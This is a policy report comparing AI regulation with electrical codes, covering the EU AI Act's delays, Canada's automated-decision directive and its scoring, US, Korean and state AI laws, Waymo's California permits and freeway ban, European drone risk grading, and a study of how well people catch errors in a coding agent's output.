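Many companies had wanted a longer pause. In July 2025 more than forty European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written a report for the Commission on Europe's competitiveness, proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The companies' best argument is that a firm that guesses at the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy in 2026 may have to rebuild its product when the standard appears in 2027. Manufacturers also complained that the Act overlapped with the laws on their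 products, and the machinery industry got most of what it wanted.

More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions, including European Digital Rights, opposed the Commission's package. The EU's data protection authorities were also worried about postponing the central protections for high-risk systems. People who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime go without those protections, and their applications will not be reconsidered when the rules begin. Postponement also rewards lateness, because companies whose experts help write the standards can benefit if the standards are late. The case for postponing the rules due in August 2026 was still strong, since neither the standards nor many of the authorities were ready. It was weaker for simple duties, such as keeping logs, that a provider could have met without a standard.

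The Commission had originally proposed that the Annex III requirements apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. A similar arrangement might have suited the NEC's exception for air conditioners. The Parliament and the Council kept only the final dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. The amendment's preamble urges the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time" but sets no consequence if they are late. If most of the standards are still missing in December 2027, providers will have to interpret Articles 8 to 15 on their own, unless lawmakers postpone the requirements again.

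## Laws and policies that name a safeguard for a particular use

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to grade each of their automated decision systems and look up the required safeguards in a table. It binds only those departments, but it is much closer to an electrical code than the EU AI Act, which sets common requirements. Some American states and cities have narrower laws that require one or two safeguards for a single use of AI. South Korea and Colorado followed the EU model more closely.

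### Which Canadian systems the directive covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies to any technology that makes or assists an "administrative decision", such as granting a work permit. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

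The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025, gives examples of what the directive does and does not cover. The directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, but not one that points a member of the public to a government website. It covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria, but not software that sorts them by age or province as the law requires.

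The directive applies to any kind of technology, so a list of if-then rules can need the same safeguards as a neural network. It also covers systems that only give an officer a score or a summary, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign off at the end. This is simpler than the EU approach, which exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision and so depends on how much influence the output has.

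The directive's scope is limited in other ways. It binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to comply as far as secrecy allows. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. Applying a system to a new group of clients counts as a significant modification, but a security patch does not. Retraining a model counts only if it significantly affects what the system can do, so someone has to test the new version before deciding whether the directive applies.

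### How a system gets its level

A department grades its own system with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures in place to reduce it. The risk questions carry the following points.

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| The project and the people it serves | 10 | 22 |
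| The system | 9 | 17 |
| The algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| The impact of the decision | 20 | 52 |
| The data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The project, the decision and its impact account for 82 points, nearly half the total. The system and its algorithm account for only 32, so the level depends more on the deployment setting than on the machine, as it would under an electrical code. The impact questions resemble those in NFPA 99 about hospital equipment. One question, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), has four possible answers on whether a decision's effects can be undone, from "reversible" to "irreversible". Another is about how long the effects last.

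The total becomes a percentage:

P = 100 × R / 169

R is the number of risk points. Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 to 100. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from R before determining the level.

A system that scores 90 risk points is at 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III. A good mitigation score lowers this to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. Any system with a raw score of roughly 51 to 59 per cent can drop from Level III to Level II in this way, and at Level II the 2023 text of the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Vapour recovery at a fuel pump also earns a lower grade, but it removes the vapour that would burn. Some of the mitigation points are for consulting other offices and keeping audit trails, which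 may be useful but do not make a wrong decision less harmful.

A more worrying rule in the instructions requires the department to select the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. An engineer who did not know whether gas collected in a pit would hardly be told to assume that it did not. Some questions, such as whether the training data is biased, include "unsure" as an option, so the department can at least record its doubt.

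The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. It must then publish the final results, so outsiders can compare its answers with what they know of the programme. Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group. One covered a system that checks air cargo for signs of explosives before loading.

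### What each level requires

An appendix to the directive lists the safeguards for each level. This account follows the April 2023 text. A revised version replaced it in June 2025 but kept the four levels.

At Level I, the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. The department must publish a plain-language explanation of the common results, but the appendix requires no peer review, staff training or special approval.

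At Level II, the system may still decide alone. The department must tell people in plain language that it uses automation, through every channel they use to apply. It must explain the decision to anyone refused a benefit or service. At least one outside expert, such as a university researcher, a contractor or a specialist from another government body, must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary of it. Alternatively, the department may publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The department must also analyse how the system affects different groups, such as women and men, and give its staff documentation on how the system works.

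At Level III, humans must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. Staff must complete training courses, and the department must publish a description of the system and have a plan for continuing its work if the system becomes unavailable. The deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the system before it operates.

Level IV adds a second expert reviewer, recurring training and a way to verify that staff have completed it. It also requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

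Some duties apply at every level. The department must set up tests for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. It must tell people how to challenge a decision. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep every released version and secure the government's right to test them. An investigator can then examine the version used to refuse a particular application, even if the supplier has since replaced it. An AI code for hospitals could copy this clause almost word for word.

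The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for all of this. The Treasury Board Secretariat's chief information officer, also a government official, oversees compliance, and a department that wants an exception must apply to a government review board. The 2023 text allows penalties for departments and individuals but leaves the Treasury Board to decide what is appropriate.

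Written as an NEC rule, the Level III entry would require a human to make the final decision whenever an automated decision has a high impact. But there is no product standard, like UL 943, that defines how much time or information the human needs, or how often reviewers must catch a planted error. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that people implementing it wanted to know "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

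The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed a more specific human role. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it. Departments would also record every override, complaint and unexpected effect. A log with no overrides in ten thousand decisions would be a reason to look more closely, though the system might also be working well.

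### One case: extending a work permit

In September 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published its assessment of a tool for work permit applications from people already in the country, many of them recent graduates of Canadian colleges and universities. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) says the tool is meant to help officers process these applications more efficiently. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to the parliamentary committee on immigration, rates the tool Level II and classes it as not using AI, though the directive treats the tool the same either way.

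According to IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, when a graduate applies for a post-graduation work permit, the tool first checks whether her application is routine, using criteria that officers developed. If it is, the tool can find her eligible. An officer then decides whether she is still admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The tool cannot refuse an application. If it does not find her eligible, an officer reviews her application by hand and may still approve it.

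At Level II, IRCC must notify applicants that it uses automation, obtain an expert review, analyse the effects on different groups and explain any refusal. Anyone can check the notice and the published review remotely. IRCC also has an officer make the final decision, which the appendix does not require.

However, eligibility has already been settled when the file reaches that officer, whose task is to assess admissibility. If the tool has wrongly found someone eligible, the officer may not catch the mistake. A rule that requires "a human decision" would need to specify which part of the decision the human must examine.

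The reviewer doesn't have to be very distant from the department either. The data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed a related IRCC model that handles permits under a working-holiday scheme. Its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* covered the accuracy of IRCC's impact assessment, the quality of the system and the remaining risk. Reviewers from another ministry can read the code and data without months of negotiation, but they work for the same government.

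The committee answer also shows how much the required safeguards depend on a system's grade. It lists at least seven immigration systems at Level II, including ones that sort visa applications and help process private sponsorships of refugees. None was graded at a level that requires a human to make the decision. A visa refusal can separate a family for years, so it is debatable whether "moderate" describes every decision in that group.

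### US federal agencies

The American federal government has a comparable policy for its own agencies, set out in the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (usually called OMB M-25-21). The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and it lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients.

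The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that agencies have to judge how the output is used, not the underlying technology. Using a general-purpose model to rank emergency patients at a veterans' hospital would almost certainly be high-impact, but using the same model to tidy up the minutes of a staff meeting would not.

For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, provide suitable human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum names these practices, but most are broad. It does not require a nurse to confirm each ranking, for example, and a hospital could argue that checking a weekly sample is suitable oversight. Unlike Canada's appendix, the memorandum applies the same list to every high-impact use, including the most dangerous.

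The firmest provision in the text that OMB published resembles an electrical inspector's order to disconnect. If a high-impact system does not perform well enough, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the problem is fixed, and must stop using it if proper mitigation is impossible.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place and be ready to report to OMB. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* describes two ways a system could lawfully run after the deadline without all of them. A small, temporary pilot may be exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it and people can opt out where possible. The same officer may also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or obstruct critical operations. The official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it, whereas a Canadian department must apply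 to a board outside the department. The number of agencies that met the deadline would be hard to interpret without knowing how many waivers they granted.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to private companies as well. It lists areas in which AI can be "high-impact", including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. A system in one of these areas is high-impact if it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company must assess in advance whether its system is high-impact and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its assessment. EU providers have no equivalent right to an official ruling before they sell a system, though one would have helped in many of the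 undecided cases in appliedAI's survey.

The act names one simple safeguard: companies must tell users beforehand that a product or service relies on high-impact AI. Its other duties are general. Companies must manage risks, prepare explanations of the system's results where technically feasible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of what they did. The same duties therefore apply to a bank's loan software and a waterworks' control software, as they would under the EU AI Act.

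The ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government announced before the act took effect that it would not impose fines for at least a year. A fine of that size would matter little to a large bank, but the bank would probably care about a public order to correct its loan software.

### American rules for a single use

The rules most like a provision in the NEC come from American states and cities. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring software. Three California laws cover companion chatbots (SB 243), messages to patients (AB 3030) and health insurance decisions (SB 1120). Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act covers therapy.

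| Law | Trigger | Named safeguard | Who must act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Software that substantially assists or replaces a hiring or promotion decision | Independent bias audit within the past year; notice to candidates | Employer or employment agency | The city's consumer and worker protection department |
| SB 243 | A chatbot that offers companionship | Protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts; regular reminders to minors | The chatbot's operator | Users, who can sue |
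| AB 3030 | Generative AI writes to a patient about clinical matters | Disclaimer, and instructions for reaching a person | Hospital, clinic or doctor's office | Health licensing bodies |
| SB 1120 | AI helps to review whether care is medically necessary | A licensed professional decides on any denial | Health insurer | State insurance regulators |
| Illinois act | AI in psychotherapy | No therapeutic conversation by AI; a licensed professional approves treatment plans | Therapists and companies that offer therapy | The state's professional licensing department |

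The New York audit centres on a calculation. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If the supermarket's CV tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies once it publishes the figure. A GFCI, by contrast, fails its test if it trips at 9 mA. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a published ratio of 0.3 could help a rejected applicant to sue. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer can therefore take a tool outside the law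 by giving its score slightly less weight than the interview, without changing the software.

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, California's chatbot law requires the chatbot to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An inspector could easily verify this by timing the reminders, but that would not show whether they help a lonely teenager. The law also requires a suicide protocol that refers users to crisis services. This protocol addresses a graver danger but is harder to test, because people in despair do not use standard phrases.

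AB 3030 lets a clinic omit the disclaimer from an AI-generated message if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message before it goes out. This is sensible, since patients care more about whether the advice is right than about who wrote it. But a patient who receives an unlabelled message cannot tell whether the doctor read it or approved forty messages in five minutes.

SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, but it does not stop an insurer from letting software approve a claim. Similarly, IRCC's work permit tool can approve applications but not refuse them. In both cases, a human reviews the decisions most likely to harm someone if they are wrong, and the organisation saves time on the easy cases.

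Illinois goes furthest by prohibiting AI from conducting therapy. AI may still handle a therapist's appointments and notes, but the patient must consent if it records or transcribes the session. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000. However, the boundary between therapy and a comforting conversation is unclear, and a general chatbot can cross it in one reply even if nobody has offered therapy. The rule is clearest for licensed professionals, who are not the main source of concern.

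Three of these laws, SB 1120, AB 3030 and the Illinois act, rely on professionals the state already licenses. Licensing gives these laws some of what product listing gives the NEC. A legislature does not have to define competent medical review from scratch if a medical board has been disciplining incompetent doctors for a century.

### Colorado and federal pre-emption

Colorado tried a broader approach in its 2024 law, SB 24-205, which covered AI that is a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also needed a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments. They had to tell people about the system, explain adverse decisions and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal to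 a human. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

The notice and the appeal are named safeguards, and a rejected tenant would know whether she had received them. The duty of reasonable care is much vaguer, and businesses objected to it most. The law has been repeatedly delayed and revised. In August 2025, the legislature moved its start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. New York's audit rule also started late, but its drafters had only one calculation to define.

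The federal government has tried to limit what states may do. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also singled out Colorado's law for criticism and called for federal legislation to override state rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

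Companies that sell in fifty states can fairly complain about fifty definitions of a high-risk decision. That complaint is weaker against a rule such as California's SB 1120, which requires insurers to use a doctor but does not require anyone to redesign a model. Rules on the place of use also fit the traditional powers of the states, which license doctors and regulate insurance. Whether states could still require a doctor's signature under a pre-emption law would depend largely on whether its wording treated that requirement as a rule about AI or about medicine.

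### Company terms

AI companies impose similar rules through their contracts. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists high-risk uses, including legal, medical, insurance and financial ones. A business that offers consumers advice in these areas must have a qualified professional review the output before it reaches them, and must disclose that it uses AI. These requirements do not apply to products sold to other businesses. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It also bars automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review.

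Like an electrical rule, these terms name a use and a safeguard. They also take effect without a legislature, as the fire insurers' wiring rules did in the 1880s. But an insurer had good reason to send an inspector, because it paid for the fire if the wiring was bad. An AI company earns money from each customer and may bear little of the cost when a customer's advice harms somebody. It can see the requests it receives, but not whether a lawyer read the answer. Its strongest penalty is to close the account, and the customer can then move to another provider or run a model on its own computers.

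### Naming a measure or asking for risk management

For the triage system, a rule like Canada's Level III entry would require the hospital to show that a human makes the final decision on each patient. An inspector could ask to watch and could check the logs to see who confirmed each ranking. Under the Korean act or Colorado's 2024 text, the inspector would start with a document and then have to judge, as under the EU AI Act, whether the oversight it describes is adequate.

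The difference in cost mainly affects small organisations. A clinic with six staff can add AB 3030's disclaimer in an afternoon, but it would probably have to hire a consultant to write a risk-management programme. The document it gets may be similar to those other clinics have bought.

Risk management works better than named measures for hazards that the drafters did not foresee. New York's audit compares selection rates across groups, so it would not detect a hiring tool that ranks all applicants at random. A competent risk assessment might detect the problem, because it starts from what could go wrong in that workplace. Naming a measure can also encourage people to stop thinking once it is in place. For example, an officer may make the final decision without ever looking at eligibility.

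Canada's directive requires testing and monitoring at every level and adds specific measures as the impact rises. This combination seems the better design, provided the added measures are specific enough. Most of the safeguards in these rules are notices, explanations or human decisions, which a legislature can write without waiting for engineers. Few involve measuring what the AI system does. Many depend on a human reviewer, but none comes with a published test for that reviewer.

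## Driverless cars and drones: permission limited to certain roads and airspace

A driverless taxi's permit can cover city streets but exclude freeways. Regulators can tie permission for cars and drones to location almost as literally as an electrical code does, because these machines are always at a definite point on a map. In hiring or triage, the deployment setting is partly an activity, which somebody has to interpret.

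### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) quotes California's legal definition, which includes the geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. The table shows the limits on three companies in March 2025, from the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025).

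| Company | Where | When | Top speed | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in four regions, and two interstates | Daytime | 40 mph | No heavy fog, snowstorms or flooding |
| Nuro | Two counties south of San Francisco | Any time | 25–35 mph | Fair, including light rain |
| Waymo | Parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles | Any time | No special limit | All rain and fog |

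Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has by far the broadest domain. Its statement covers freeways, rural roads and car parks, and rules out driverless trips only when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

The maker proposes the domain. Outsiders cannot work out a vehicle's complete domain by testing it, according to AVSC, an industry group. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8*, which contains the current rules, also requires the maker to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain. The maker must describe what a car will do if conditions change during a trip, such as pull out of traffic and stop, and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Makers of ordinary cars must first drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another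 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV approves the application if it is complete and the evidence satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

An electrical code gives every manufacturer the same list of rooms. In California, each maker of driverless vehicles writes its own list of roads, which makes sense when one company builds slow delivery robots and another builds taxis. But the state's rules don't require a particular sensor for freeways. They require some equipment on every road, such as a recorder that keeps sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. To get permission for a new type of road, a maker mostly needs more evidence.

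### Widening a domain and cutting it back

A maker needs a new approval to add a type of road or an area, change the hours, drop a weather restriction or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. For ordinary cars, it must also drive at least 25,000 test miles in the proposed domain. In November 2025 the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory, which in Northern California had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The new territory included Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo also needed the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan before it could carry paying passengers there, and it requested that approval in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

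A new version of the driving software is not on the list of changes that need an amended application. Waiting for approval of every update would delay urgent repairs, but an update can change how a car behaves on every street it already serves.

Under rules it adopted in April 2026, the DMV can also cut back a domain by limiting a company's fleet, area, road types or hours, or by requiring a human in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company may then demand a hearing within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied from the company's data that the problem is fixed.

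Since July 2026, local emergency officials have been able to close an area to driverless cars during a fire or similar incident. A company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of the officials' message.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo suspended freeway trips in May 2026 after its robotaxis drove into closed construction areas. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in federal records, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update and resumed freeway trips later in the year.

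On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

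The order applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for deployment, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Rides on city streets continued, and Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to California freeways, and the DMV gave no date for that return.

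The California DMV had been much harsher with Cruise, a rival driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the outright suspension of Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, which gave the department little reason to trust Cruise's cars on any road.

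### Why the DMV could withdraw one setting

Waymo's permit listed freeways separately, and the recall report described a defect specific to freeway construction zones. Because Waymo owned every affected car, it could change the whole fleet's routes without waiting for private owners to install anything. Passengers could still reach most destinations by slower roads, so the ban inconvenienced them less than a full suspension would have, which makes such an order easier to issue early.

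The choice of boundary mattered most. The order keeps Waymo's cars off freeways, which are marked on the cars' maps. An order to stay out of construction zones would have achieved little, because the cars did not reliably recognise or avoid them. The freeway boundary is much cruder and excludes many miles of safe road. As with bathrooms in the electrical code, the regulator used an easily identified place as a proxy for a hazard that is harder to identify.

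City streets also have roadworks, and the same company's software drives there. Lower speeds make the software's mistakes less dangerous, but not necessarily less frequent. The main argument for leaving city service unchanged is its crash record.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

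The company compares its own crash rate with an estimate of how often human drivers crash in the places where it operates. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The human rate is less certain because people do not report every minor injury to the police, so analysts have to estimate the missing cases.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The two percentages measure different things, since IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. Together they make it hard to argue that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers overall.

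They are weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo's January letter to the utilities commission says the human benchmarks are for surface streets, which exclude freeways. An overall average can also hide poor performance in one setting. Suppose that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets but twice as many on freeways, that freeways made up 5 per cent of the miles, and that human drivers crashed equally often on both. Waymo's cars would still have 76 per cent fewer injury crashes overall.

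The comparison also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. The three cars on Route 101 drove into an area where people work on foot, but they added nothing to the injury count. The distance driven is also too short to reveal much about deaths. American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles, so average human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over the same distance.

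### How Europe grades a drone flight

California decides whether a car may use a given type of road. European drone regulators go further and use the flight's location to determine which safeguards the operator needs. Their method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted the current version, 2.5, in 2025. Small drones that stay low and within the pilot's sight mostly fly under simpler rules. For riskier flights, the operator works through SORA and applies to the national aviation authority for permission. SORA covers both remotely piloted and largely automatic drones.

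The first step is to score the ground risk, which is the danger to people below the drone. The score depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live or gather in the area below. The table shows the scores for the two smallest of SORA's five size classes.

| People per square kilometre | Drone up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Drone up to 3 m and 35 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled area without bystanders | 1 | 1 |
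| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 |

The operator can lower the score with proven measures, such as a parachute that softens the impact. The next step is to grade the air risk, the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, from "a" (very unlikely) to "d" (busy airspace, for example around a large airport). The score and the grade together give a level from I to VI.

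| Ground risk | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

A score above 7 takes the flight out of SORA and into rules closer to those for crewed aircraft.

Suppose a surveying company wants to fly a drone 100 metres up, beyond the pilot's sight, in uncontrolled airspace far from any airport. The drone is 90 centimetres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. Over fields with 20 people per square kilometre, the ground risk is 3 and the air risk is b, which puts the flight at level II. Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk is 5 and the air risk is c, which puts the same kind of flight at level IV. The air risk is higher over towns because SORA assumes more low-flying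 traffic there, such as helicopters.

The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. At level II, the operator needs only low assurance of its own competence and no special proof that the drone's design is reliable. At level IV, it needs high assurance of its competence and medium assurance of the design's reliability. For low assurance, the operator can largely declare that it complies. For medium assurance, it must show evidence such as test results, and for high assurance, a competent outside party must check the claim.

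Level II corresponds to losing control of the drone about once in 100 flight hours, and level IV to about once in 10,000. The population bands for the town and the fields also differ by a factor of 100, so the expected harm to people on the ground is roughly the same in both places.

If the company adds a parachute, with medium proof that it works, the ground risk over the town falls from 5 to 4. The flight stays at level IV because a parachute does not reduce the air risk, such as the risk of hitting a helicopter. To reach level III, the company would also have to show that few aircraft use that airspace, or fly at a place and time with few aircraft.

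SORA also considers where the drone could go by mistake. The operator must assess the surrounding area, out to at least five kilometres for this drone. How reliably the drone must stay inside its boundary depends on how many people are in that area, so a flight over fields beside a packed stadium may need stronger containment than one in open country. The weak point is the population data, because a map of where people live can show a stadium as empty during a match.

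### What most AI uses lack

SORA resembles an electrical code more closely than California's permits do, and its grades work much like the hazardous-area zones at a petrol station. Both SORA and the permits depend on a boundary that the machine can detect. A car or drone can compare its position with a map and stop before crossing a line, but an office chatbot receives a block of text and often cannot determine whether it is a hiring exercise for students or a real list of applicants.

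Regulators can also measure how much driverless cars and drones are used. California requires quarterly reports of the miles each company drives, so the DMV can turn a count of crashes into a rate. Drone operators log flight hours. By contrast, a regulator who learns that hiring software wrongly rejected twenty applicants can't calculate a rate without knowing how many applications the software handled, and few hiring laws require anyone to report that number.

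Driverless car companies in California must also report crashes, stranded vehicles and certain system failures. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices can record dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Other road users also see and film the cars, as one did on Interstate 280, whereas an applicant whom software ranks too low usually sees only a rejection.

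Finally, Waymo writes the software, owns the cars and runs the service, so the DMV needed to send its order to only one company. Control of the hospital's triage system is split among the provider, the hospital and perhaps the developer of the underlying model. To limit the system to adults, for example, a health regulator would first have to find out which of them could make that change. The hospital could probably do it fastest, by removing children from the queue that the system receives.

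## What a mandatory AI safeguard could consist of, and how it could be tested

Even if a health regulator knew which company to instruct, it would have to decide what that company must install. No single device can do for AI what a GFCI does for a circuit, because the computer that carries out a dose cannot easily distinguish a wrong one from a right one. The table lists six candidate safeguards, the failure each addresses and a possible way to test it.

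| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A wrong output leads to an action | Plant known errors and count how many the reviewer stops |
| Limits on permissions | The system acts outside its task | Attempt forbidden actions from the system's account |
| Logging | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Compare the log with an independent record |
| Output filter | Recognisably harmful output gets through | Feed in harmful and harmless examples and count both kinds of mistake |
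| Disclosure | People do not know that they should check or object | Ask a sample of users what they understood |
| Fallback to a process without AI | Work stops or goes wrong when the AI fails | Switch the AI off and time the staff |

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Several laws described in earlier sections already require a human decision, and companies rely on human judgement too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74 per cent depended mainly on people to evaluate the work.

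In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and contained a "silent" error that passed the checks in the last two. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

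The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had a result, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so requiring reviewers to certify that they are sure would achieve little. Time was a better sign than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a silent error and 5.8 when they missed it. But repairing code also takes time, so a compulsory waiting period might delay careless reviewers without helping them catch more errors.

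Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall share of silent errors fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Either feedback or practice may have caused the improvement.

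Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is worrying for anyone who has to approve a long series of mostly correct outputs, though the size of the drop is very uncertain because those 11 tasks came from only six people.

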